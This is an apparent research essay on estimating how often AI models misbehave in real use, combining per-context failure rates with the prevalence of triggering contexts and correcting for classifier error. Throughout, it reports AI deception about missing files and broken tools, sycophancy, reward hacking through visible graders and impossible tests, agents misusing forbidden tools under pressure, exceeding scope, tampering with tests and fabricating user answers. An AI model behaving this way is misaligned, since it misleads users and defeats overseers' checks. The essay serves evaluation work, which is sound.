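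Pushback is a borderline case. If the unit is a single turn, Claude's earlier replies are part of the context, and an evaluator can see the pushback before the next reply. But Anthropic counted whole conversations, so some of the sycophancy may have come before the pushback. A blunter model would also provoke more pushback. The 18% therefore describes Claude's conversations well but is a poor conditional rate to apply to another model.

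For the three behaviors that evaluators test most, these strata satisfy the rule:

| Behavior | Triggering context | What to look for before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Missing file or image | The request refers to an attachment that isn't there |
| Deception | Failed tool | The latest tool call returned an error or nothing |
| Sycophancy | Stated opinion | The user asserts a claim instead of asking about it |
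| Sycophancy | Request for praise | The user shares their own work and asks how good it is |
| Reward hacking | Tests that no honest solution can pass | The tests contradict the instructions or each other |
| Reward hacking | Visible grader | The model can read the code that will score it |

The deception rows match OpenAI's missing-image and broken-browser tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made up answers about missing images more often than earlier models. Yet it was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, a lower rate than GPT-5.1's, so the overall rate fell even though the rate in one triggering context rose. OpenAI traced part of the rise to prompts with strict format demands, such as an instruction to output only an integer, which the model cannot follow while also reporting that the image is missing. Because these demands are visible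 in the prompt, an evaluator could put such requests in their own stratum.

For sycophancy, how the user phrases a claim can matter more than its topic. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, each in 11 versions. Sycophancy was near zero when the user asked the question and much higher when the user asserted the same claim. An evaluator who sorted the prompts by topic would miss most of this difference. Dubois and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 15, so an evaluator who wanted a failure rate would have to choose the score at which a response counts as a failure.

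METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides the evidence for the visible-grader stratum. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, where it could read the whole scoring function. The visible grader may not account for the whole gap, because the second set may also be harder and METR used different supporting software and detection methods for it. Rates also vary within the stratum. On one task with a visible grader, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

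NIST, the US standards agency, describes work in which researchers made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated on most of these impossible tests.

A way of splitting traffic that works for one model may be useless for another. Splitting by whether the prompt forbids cheating would work well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because an instruction against hard-coding answers more than halved its hacking of impossible tasks. The same split would not be worth making for o3. On one METR task, o3 hacked in 80% of runs with no such instruction and in 70% to 95% with various requests not to cheat, according to figures reprinted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). With 20 runs for each prompt, differences of that size could easily be chance.

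Evaluators can also use a model to define the strata. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on models that write code, includes methods that give each input a risk score, group inputs with similar scores, and sample at random within each group. These strata are harder to describe, but evaluators don't have to think of the triggers first.

### Failures in ordinary contexts

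Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of triggering contexts, and these make up 0.1% of traffic. Failures in triggering contexts then account for 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% of all requests, or 200 per million. An evaluator who reports 0.02% as the deployment rate assumes the model never fails in the other 99.9% of traffic.

Suppose the evaluator has also tested 1,000 ordinary requests and found no failures. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ clean responses in a row is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

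$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean prompts are compatible with an ordinary failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so the deployment rate could be as high as 0.32%, sixteen times what the triggers contribute. Bringing the bound on ordinary failures down to 0.02% takes 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 clean prompts. Even then the total could be 0.04%, twice the triggers' share.

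The evaluator may not get 15,000 clean responses even from a very good model. If the true failure rate in ordinary contexts is 0.01%, a sample of that size has only a 22% chance of containing no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 0.03%.

The ordinary prompts also have to be a random sample of ordinary traffic. Benign prompts that evaluators wrote as controls are likely to be easier than what users send, so finding no misbehavior on them does not put an upper bound on the rate of misbehavior in real use.

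When failures are this rare, the grader's errors matter too. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand would raise about 15 false alarms in 15,000 replies, far more than the one or two real failures. METR's two methods for finding reward hacks had very high false-positive rates, so staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand. Such review doesn't recover failures the grader misses. If a grader catches 84% of failures, as OpenAI's deception monitor did on an internal dataset, the upper bound on the failure rate after 15,000 prompts with no flagged failures rises from 0.02% to 0.024%.

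The ordinary term becomes more important as developers train models on the known triggers. After an incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If a model never fails in triggering contexts, $t\,r_T$ is zero and any remaining failures occur in the contexts that the test leaves out. But a score of 0% has a margin of error, since zero failures on 100 tasks would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

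### Test triggers are usually more extreme than natural ones

The main problem with this method is that the test examples for a stratum are rarely typical of it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or a forbidden, harmful one. The safe tool failed on every call, and the error message attributed the failure to the system behind the tool, so that the agent wouldn't try to fix its call. The agent then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, for example about time or money, from increasingly senior people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall misuse score of 79%.

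These runs all belong to the failed-tool stratum, but most tool failures in ordinary use are very different. Many tools work on the second try, the user may be happy to wait, and a harmful substitute is seldom available. Multiplying 79% by the share of traffic with a failed tool would therefore give an estimate that is far too high. Small details of the setup also affect scores. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the tool's description still warned of the consequences.

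One remedy is to grade the triggers by intensity and treat each grade as a stratum. Suppose the 20% in the earlier example came from a test with equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe triggers, but nearly all triggers in real use are mild.

| Trigger | Share of test triggers | Share of natural triggers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 33.3% | 90% | 2% |
| Moderate | 33.3% | 9% | 10% |
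| Severe | 33.3% | 1% | 48% |
| All triggers | | | 20% in the test, 3.2% in traffic |

If triggers make up 0.1% of traffic, they now contribute 0.0032% instead of 0.02%. The estimate from the test was six times too high, even though the model behaved the same way in testing and in use at every level of intensity.

PropensityBench could supply a rate for each grade of pressure, since it has a baseline without pressure as well as the twelve levels. An evaluator would have to read these rates cumulatively, because an agent reaches the fourth message only if it resisted the first three, which leaves the more resistant agents in the test. For a user who sends four such messages, the right comparison is the share of agents that misbehaved at any of the first four.

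Evaluators should measure which triggers are severe, because intuition can rank them wrongly. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, sycophancy increased as expected with the user's certainty, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that work with images, reports nearly the reverse for other kinds of pressure. A bare statement of the wrong answer produced sycophantic answers 58% of the time on average, an appeal to authority 45%, and an appeal to what other people think 40%. The order can also depend on the model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, pushback with no content changed Gemma-2-9B's answers on 0.8% of questions, its lowest rate in any condition. The same pushback changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers on 38.6% of questions, compared with 32.8% for a single stated opinion.

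Prompts matched on intensity can still differ in wording. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewrote 371 role-play scenarios to sound more like real requests, and the rate of deceptive responses fell by an average of about 25 percentage points across six models. Some of this drop probably came from changes to the task. One original scenario asks the model to play an employee spreading rumors about a colleague, while in the rewrite a user asks for advice on how to spread them.

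If the evaluator has access to real traffic, a better remedy is to sample triggering requests from it at random and have the model answer them. Mild and severe triggers then appear in their real proportions, so the evaluator doesn't have to grade their severity. But if only 0.1% of requests are triggering, the evaluator has to screen about 200,000 to find 200.

The draw has to be random. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that choosing the most representative example from each cluster of similar requests does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Selecting real conversations by their outcome is worse. Anthropic tested newer versions of Claude by having them continue real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Anthropic describes this as a test under deliberately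 adverse conditions. The conversations are natural, but the result is not a conditional rate for any stratum that an evaluator could count in traffic.

Researchers without access to private logs can look for natural triggers in WildChat, though some kinds are scarce there. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two thirds of conversations had at most two user turns, so users had little chance to keep pushing back. Their predictions were also much worse for the kinds of misbehavior most connected with tools and long tasks.

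### Dividing the grading effort

For the most precise deployment rate, the evaluator can again use Neyman allocation. With yes-or-no outcomes, the number of graded responses in each stratum should satisfy

$$n_k \propto t_k \sqrt{r_k (1 - r_k)}.$$

In the running example, suppose the failure rate in ordinary contexts is 0.01%. Multiplying each stratum's share of traffic by its standard deviation gives 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 for triggering contexts and 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for ordinary ones. In proportion to these products, about 385 of 10,000 graded responses should come from triggering contexts. A random sample would include about 10.

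*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the labels needed for this calculation are not available when sampling starts. The usual solution is to take a small pilot sample from each stratum, but this can badly misallocate prompts when failures are rare. If 1,000 ordinary prompts produce no failures and the evaluator enters a rate of zero, the formula gives ordinary contexts no further prompts, and the bound on the deployment rate stays at 0.32%.

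A simple fix is to add half a failure to the count and one response to the total. Williams and colleagues use this adjustment, called Jeffreys smoothing, to avoid dividing by zero when they compare rates. Zero failures in 1,000 responses becomes a rate of 0.05%, and the formula then gives about 176 of 10,000 responses in triggering contexts.

If responses in one stratum cost more to produce or grade, the evaluator should divide each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per response. For example, if each triggering context is a long coding session that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary reply, the ratio of triggering to ordinary responses falls by a factor of ten.

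Splitting the sample doesn't always make the estimate of the overall failure rate much more precise. Among 15,000 requests drawn at random from all traffic, about 15 would be triggering contexts, and the model would fail on about three of them. Three failures in 15,000 give an upper bound of about 0.05%, against 0.04% for a split sample with 15,000 ordinary prompts and no failures among them. But the random sample gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate in triggering contexts, since three failures in 15 are compatible with a rate from about 4% to 48%. An evaluator who wants to know how the model handles broken tools should set a minimum sample size for that stratum. With 300 triggering contexts, the standard error on a 20% failure rate is 2.3 percentage points.

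Separate rates also make the estimate easier to update. If a tool becomes less reliable after release and the trigger prevalence $t$ doubles, the evaluator can update $t$ without running the model again, provided the new tool failures resemble the old ones.

### Reporting a range when prevalence is uncertain

Evaluators often know the trigger prevalence only roughly, say between 0.03% and 0.3%. If the system fails in 20% of triggering contexts, those contexts contribute between 0.006% and 0.06% to the deployment failure rate. If it had no failures on 15,000 ordinary prompts, ordinary contexts contribute between zero and 0.02%. Evaluators should then report a deployment rate between 0.006% and 0.08% (60 to 800 failures per million requests). They should also give the prevalence, the failure rate in triggering contexts and the number of ordinary prompts, so that a reader with a better prevalence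 figure can recalculate the range.

The evaluator can also use the range to decide what to measure next. If the developer can accept a rate of 0.1%, the whole range is below the limit, and a more exact prevalence wouldn't change the decision. If the limit were 0.05%, the prevalence would be the largest source of uncertainty. Had the evaluator tested only 1,000 ordinary prompts and found no misbehavior, the upper end of the range would be 0.36%, most of it from the ordinary term, so the evaluator should then grade more ordinary responses.

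Uncertainty about severity widens the range further. If the failure rate in natural triggers could be anywhere from 3.2% to 20%, the triggers' contribution could be as low as 0.001%, and it now spans a factor of about 60. This combines the lowest prevalence with the lowest failure rate and the highest with the highest, which is the cautious way to report it. If the two errors are independent, both extremes are unlikely to occur together, and the evaluator can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The prevalence is uncertain by a factor of 3.2 either way around its middle value and the failure rate by a factor of 2.5. The combined factor is

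$$10^{\sqrt{(\log_{10} 3.2)^2 + (\log_{10} 2.5)^2}} \approx 4.4.$$

The middle values multiply to about 0.0076%, and the triggers' contribution is probably between 0.0017% and 0.033%. This narrower range is appropriate only if the original ranges were honest estimates at roughly 95% confidence.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to uncertainty about the prevalence of triggering contexts. If a new model fails in 5% of triggering contexts and the old one in 20%, failures in those contexts fall by three quarters whatever their prevalence. The drop in the overall failure rate still depends on prevalence. If both models fail in 0.02% of ordinary contexts, the overall rate falls by 17% at a prevalence of 0.03% and by 56% at 0.3%.

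## Measuring how often triggering contexts occur

Estimates of how often triggering contexts occur have to come from records of real use, and all the available records are incomplete. Developers can search their own logs but usually exclude large parts of them. Outside researchers have conversations from volunteers and posts by users with complaints. There is also far too much traffic for people to read, so a model does most of the counting. When a context is rare, the model's false positives can easily outnumber the real cases.

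### Developers' own logs

A developer can run a classifier over its logged conversations and count how many it flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often three sensitive contexts occur in ChatGPT traffic.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
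| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together, because some users and messages show more than one sign. In the second row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

An evaluator has to use the column whose unit matches that of the conditional rate. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 fell short of the desired behavior 8% of the time. If each result represents one reply, multiplying 8% by the 0.01% of messages gives about 8 poor replies per million messages. Multiplying it by the 0.07% of users would give 56 per million, which isn't a rate per message or per user. Even 8 per million is probably too high, because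 OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw a bad response.

OpenAI's samples can also miss a lot of traffic. To measure misbehavior by the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies use the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

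Several contexts that evaluators test are probably more common in the missing traffic than in the sample. Coding agents run into failed tools and contradictory tests far more often than chat users do. When someone mentions three files but uploads only two, the conversation contains a missing-file context, but the uploads exclude it from the sample. People may also prefer a Temporary Chat for the subjects on which they are most vulnerable.

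If a sample leaves out a share $e$ of traffic, the overall prevalence is

$$t = (1 - e)\,t_{\text{seen}} + e\,t_{\text{unseen}}.$$

Suppose the sample leaves out 30% of traffic, and the triggering context occurs in 0.1% of the traffic it covers. The overall prevalence is 0.07% if the context never occurs in the missing part, and 0.37% if it is ten times as common there. A larger sample that leaves out the same traffic doesn't narrow this range. Williams and colleagues say that their estimates best represent the filtered slice of traffic, and an evaluator who can't measure the rest should limit the claim in the same way.

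Some triggering contexts can be identified even in logs that contain no text. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, studied a week of records from the coding agent in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The records cover 95 million turns, each consisting of one user request and everything the agent did in response. They leave out prompts, code and model output but include whether each tool call succeeded.

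Liu and colleagues report tool failures in 9% of turns. This may be an undercount, because it matches the size of a single group, 9.1% of turns, in which the agent retried repeatedly and typically made 36 model calls. A turn with one failed call and a quick recovery probably falls in another group. Terminal commands made up 17% of tool calls and failed about 27% of the time. At an average of 7.6 tool calls per turn, that is about 35 failed commands per 100 turns, and they are unlikely to have all occurred in the same nine turns.

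The 9% figure could overestimate how often agents face a broken tool, though. A failed command is often a build that didn't compile, and the agent can learn what to fix from the error message. In OpenAI's deception test, by contrast, the browsing tool never worked. An evaluator would need the text of the sessions to tell these situations apart.

### Summaries that protect privacy

Developers have good reasons not to let staff read users' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without anyone reading them. It works in several steps:

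1. A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

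Analysts then see the groups and their sizes. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so measuring prevalence this way is fairly cheap.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with a known mix of topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The errors hardly matter for a large category like web and mobile app development, which accounts for over 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, but they would matter a great deal for a rare one. If the 6% of misplaced conversations were spread evenly over 20 categories, each category would gain 0.3% of the total. A category with a true share of 0.1% would then appear about four times its real size.

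The minimum group size can also hide rare contexts completely. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example cutoff. In a run on 100,000 conversations, that cutoff would remove every group smaller than 0.05% of the sample.

Many triggering contexts aren't confined to one topic. Tools fail and users insist on false claims in conversations about all kinds of subjects, so these cases are scattered over thousands of topic groups. To count them, the analyst needs a model to answer a specific question about each conversation, such as whether the user disputed the assistant's answer. Anthropic counted pushback this way in its study of personal guidance.

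Tamkin and colleagues left out business and API customers, so their results, like those of Williams and colleagues, mainly describe individuals using a chat app.

### Public chats and coding sessions

WildChat offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to people who agreed to the release of their de-identified conversations. It collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024.

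People who know that strangers may read their conversations are probably less likely to bring up a personal crisis. Sheahan and Carroll expected WildChat to under-represent sensitive uses for this reason. Most WildChat conversations are also too short for contexts that take several turns to develop, and in 3% of their sample the user sent only a greeting.

Each collection has its own mix of uses. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators. LMSYS-1M-Chat, another public collection, has more conversations in which people test what the model can do and where it will refuse. Using LMSYS-1M-Chat to estimate how often ordinary users try to get around a model's rules would therefore probably give too high a figure.

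The age of WildChat is probably a small problem for contexts that depend mainly on people, such as users asking for praise of their own work, but it is a large problem for contexts that depend on the product. WildChat has very little agentic work, so a search for tool failures would find almost none, although they are common in the Copilot records. Even so, misbehavior rates estimated from WildChat were within a factor of about three of production rates on average.

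*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work with a tool called Entire. The September 2026 version contains 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in about 46% of prompts.

This is much higher than the figure of about 16% in Anthropic's guidance study, even though that figure counts whole conversations, which give a user several chances to push back. But much of the pushback in SWE-chat has little to do with sycophancy. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections, reports that the code doesn't work, and users changing their minds about what they want. A developer who says the program still crashes is usually right, so an agent that agrees is usually not being sycophantic.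 To measure how often users press a false claim, an evaluator would have to relabel the prompts using a narrower definition.

The sessions come from only 589 users, and about 16% are from the repository of the company that makes Entire. That repository supplied 61% of the prompts in one topic, debugging version-control metadata, where the pushback rate reached 74%. With about 30 sessions per user, the sessions are not independent. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

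$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of sessions per user and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's sessions are. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 18,000 sessions are worth about 4,600 independent ones.

SWE-chat also misses some of the worst sessions. If a user gives up on the agent's work entirely, the log never reaches the public repository. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a zero. The measured share of contexts with a frustrated user could be too low for the same reason.

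Figures from a growing collection can also change quickly. Between the April and September versions of SWE-chat, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. An evaluator who uses a prevalence figure from SWE-chat should state the version.

### Reports from users

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. Its makers gathered public posts and had a model sort them into categories, which can overlap. The published reports come from GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong, and nobody has verified them. Of these reports, 43.4% involve agents doing more than the user asked, 17.2% destructive actions, 9.1% sycophancy and 6.0% reward hacking.

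These are shares of reports, and they don't show how often anything happens in use. The expected number of reports of one kind of failure is

$$N \times r \times v,$$

where $N$ is the number of times people used an agent, $r$ is the failure rate, and $v$ is the chance that someone notices a failure, posts about it and has the post collected. The website supplies only the product. Suppose sycophancy occurs in one session in 1,000 and one case in 1,000 leads to a report, while agents delete files in one session in 10,000 and one case in ten leads to a report. The collection will then contain ten times as many reports of deleted files, although sycophancy is ten times as common.

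These two behaviors probably differ a lot in $v$, because people notice when their files disappear, but someone who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain. A rise in reports over time is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from more use, more failures or more interest in the subject.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. Incidents with both are more likely to attract attention and be written up, so this count doesn't show that agents that overreach are usually deceptive.

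Collections like these are still useful for choosing strata. Reward Hacking in the Wild has 45 reports of agents tampering with tests and 49 of agents misusing credentials. If an evaluator has no triggering contexts for one of these failures, the reports are a good reason to add a stratum for it and then measure how often that stratum occurs in traffic.

### Classifier errors when the context is rare

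A classifier's *sensitivity* ($Se$) is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* ($Sp$) is the share of other requests that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is $t$, the share of traffic that the classifier flags is

$$a = Se \cdot t + (1 - Sp)(1 - t).$$

Suppose 0.1% of requests are triggering contexts, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 triggering contexts and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 requests. It therefore flags 1.09% of traffic, about eleven times the true prevalence, and only 8% of its flags are correct. OpenAI makes the same point about its mental-health figures, comparing them to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

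Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening. Solving the equation for $t$ gives

$$\hat t = \frac{a + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate. But most flags are false alarms, so the estimate is accurate only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99% when it is actually 98.9%, the classifier flags 1.19% of traffic and the corrected estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it is actually 99.1%, the corrected estimate is slightly below zero.

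An error in the sensitivity distorts the estimate much less. If the classifier catches 80% of real cases but the evaluator believes it catches 90%, the corrected estimate is 0.089%, only 11% too low.

Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 40,000 labeled ordinary requests. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be from about zero to 0.2%. These requests also have to be typical of traffic, because a classifier that rarely raises false alarms on simple prompts may raise many on long or ambiguous ones.

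Classifier errors matter less when the context is common. The classifier that labeled pushback in SWE-chat agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 prompts. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 79%, correcting for its errors only changes the estimated prevalence from 46% to 43%. But the direction of the errors still matters. The prevalence would be about 25% if all the errors were false alarms, and about 67% if they were all misses.

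The worst mistake is to combine a prevalence from one definition of the context with a conditional rate from another. Suppose the model misbehaves in 20% of real triggering contexts and 0.01% of others. Multiplying 20% by the 1.09% of traffic that the classifier flags gives 0.22%, but misbehavior in triggering contexts actually makes up 0.02% of traffic. If the evaluator instead has the model answer a random sample of flagged requests, it will misbehave in about 1.7% of them, because most are false alarms. Multiplying 1.7% by 1.09% gives 0.018%, which is the correct contribution from flagged requests. Flagged requests are a valid stratum as long as the evaluator uses them for both numbers. The evaluator also has to sample the unflagged requests, because they include the triggering contexts that the classifier missed.

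### Auditing flagged and unflagged requests

An evaluator can avoid relying on an assumed specificity by having people check a random sample of flagged requests and a random sample of unflagged ones. If $P$ is the share of the flagged sample that is really triggering and $M$ is the share of the unflagged sample that is, then

$$\hat t = a P + (1 - a) M.$$

The first term is easy to estimate. In the example, reading 500 flagged requests would turn up about 41 real cases, which gives a contribution of 0.09% with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points.

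The second term is much harder to estimate, because the classifier missed only 100 real cases among 989,110 unflagged requests. A sample of 500 unflagged requests will contain no missed cases about 95% of the time. By the rule of three, the share of missed cases could then be as high as 0.6%, and the total prevalence as high as 0.68%. Lowering the bound on missed cases to 0.01% would take a sample of about 30,000 unflagged requests with no real cases among them.

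If the classifier gives each request a score, the evaluator can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff, where most missed cases probably are, and weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability. This works as long as requests with very low scores still have some chance of selection.

The annotators who check the sample also make mistakes. Baumann and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 85 of 90 cases. If an annotator wrongly labels one unflagged request in 1,000 as triggering, the estimated prevalence rises by 0.1 percentage points, which doubles it in this example. An audit of unflagged requests produces few positive labels, so a second annotator can check them all.

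### The same problem with graders of misbehavior

A grader is also a classifier for rare events, so its performance on a test set is a poor guide to how many of its flags will be correct in real traffic. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested models as graders on a set of conversations with more problem cases than production has. This is a sensible way to compare graders, but the share of flags that are correct depends on how common failures are. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, 97% of its flags are correct when 30% of conversations contain a failure, but only 8% are correct when 0.1% do.

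Sheahan also used the judges to search ChatGPT logs for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. Worsening mood is useful for finding failures, but it is a poor triggering context because, like pushback, it is often a reaction to what the model has already said.

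Evaluators tend to check flagged cases more carefully than missed cases. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organization Transluce used a model to judge 8,600 coding sessions, most of them from SWE-chat or its own staff's work. A second model then argued against each flag for severe misbehavior and decided whether to overturn it. This guards against exaggerating the problem, but it can only lower the measured rate. Transluce also compared the judge with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts, which can reveal common misses but not rare ones. If people read 100 unflagged sessions and find nothing severe, up to 3% of such sessions could still contain a severe case, more than the roughly 2% rate that Transluce measured for each behavior.

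False alarms also make models look more alike than they are. OpenAI's deception rates for representative conversations, 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, count everything its monitor flagged. If the monitor catches 84% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the corrected rates are 4.6% and 1.3%, and the ratio between them rises from 2.3 to 3.5. The published figures fit any false-alarm rate from zero to about 2.1%, the point at which false alarms would account for all of gpt-5-thinking's flags. Having people check a random sample of each model's flagged conversations would show how much of each rate is real deception.

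## Why triggering contexts may be rarer or commoner than assumed

An evaluator who hasn't measured how often a triggering context occurs has to guess, and the guess can be too high or too low. A scenario that takes a page to describe will almost never happen in full, but many of the problems in such scenarios, like a tool that returns nothing, happen to ordinary users every day.

### Scenarios that need several conditions at once

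Some tests combine difficulties. OpenAI described its offline tests for GPT-5.1 as close to a "worst case". They were typically very long conversations that OpenAI had seeded with bad replies from earlier models. A real conversation matches such a test only if it is very long and already contains bad replies.

Suppose a coding test has four conditions, and the evaluator has a rough idea of how common each one is. The percentages are invented.

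| Condition | Share of all sessions | Share of sessions that meet every condition above it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool the task needs is broken | 2% | 2% |
| The user has a deadline | 5% | 20% |
| A forbidden shortcut would finish the task | 1% | 10% |
| Nobody is watching the agent | 20% | 50% |
| Product | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Multiplying the shares in the middle column gives 2 sessions per million, which makes the test look irrelevant to real use. But that calculation assumes the conditions are independent, and they probably aren't. A broken tool delays the work, so its users are more likely to be short of time. Complicated projects have more tools that can break and also more shortcuts. The correct calculation multiplies conditional shares,

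$$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)\,P(D \mid A, B, C),$$

and with the right-hand column it gives 200 per million, a hundred times as many.

Correlation can also make the combination rarer, for example if teams that give agents access to risky shortcuts watch them more closely. If the evaluator knows only the middle column, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 1%, which is the share of the rarest condition. The top of that range is 5,000 times the estimate that assumes independence.

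Directly counting the sessions that meet all four conditions is safer, starting with a rare condition that software can detect. If 1% of sessions offer the forbidden shortcut and 0.02% meet all four conditions, then one in fifty sessions with a shortcut meets all four. Reading 1,000 sessions with a shortcut would therefore turn up about 20 matches. Finding 20 in a random sample of all sessions would mean reading about 100,000.

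The test may also include conditions that the failure doesn't need, which evaluators can check by removing them one at a time. If the model misbehaves just as often with no deadline and with someone watching, the triggering context is any session with a broken tool and a shortcut. Even if those two conditions are independent, they occur together in 0.02% of sessions, a hundred times the share with all four conditions.

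### Triggers that are everyday events

Failed tools, impossible tasks and users who want agreement are triggering contexts that can arise without a coincidence. About 9% of turns in the Copilot records included a failed tool call, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment.

An ordinary fault can also produce behavior that would look contrived in a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen questions. The agent treated each empty reply as a specific choice by the user. After it saved these supposed decisions to a file, the user asked where the answers had come from.

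Sheahan found similar cases in ChatGPT logs where users weren't trying to make the model fail. One user had just felt an earthquake and asked where it was centered. The assistant relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake, and repeated the mistake when the user questioned it. Another user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and got one that deleted entire rows.

Stress tests should exaggerate the production rate less if triggers are common, and two tests of GPT-5.1 came close to that rate. OpenAI found the model deceptive in 7.7% of production traffic, compared with 9.4% of browsing tasks with a broken tool and 11.8% of prompts resembling traffic that had previously led to deception. The rates were higher on impossible coding tasks (17.6%) and questions about missing images (about 34%). An evaluator who divided any of these four test scores by ten would have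 estimated a production rate less than half the one OpenAI found. For GPT-5.2, the production rate fell to 1.6%, and all four tests exaggerated it by a larger factor than they had for GPT-5.1.

Similar rates in tests and real use don't prove that the known triggers are common, because a model can fail often in contexts that nobody has classed as triggering. OpenAI's production measure also counts more kinds of deception than the broken-tool test does, including answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning.

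Retries add to the number of triggering turns. Suppose a model makes up a result 20% of the time when its search tool is broken. A user who asks once and retries four times creates five triggering turns, although an engineer's record of outages would show only one broken tool. If the attempts are independent, that user has a 67% chance of getting at least one made-up result.

Some people produce far more triggering conversations than others. Suppose 2% of users insist on false claims in 40% of their conversations, everyone else does so in 0.5% of theirs, and the 2% each have five times as many conversations as other users. Then 4.2% of all conversations contain the trigger. A study that sampled one conversation from each user would put the figure at 1.3%. A study of 50 volunteers would have a 36% chance of including none of the persistent users, in which case it would find about 0.5%.

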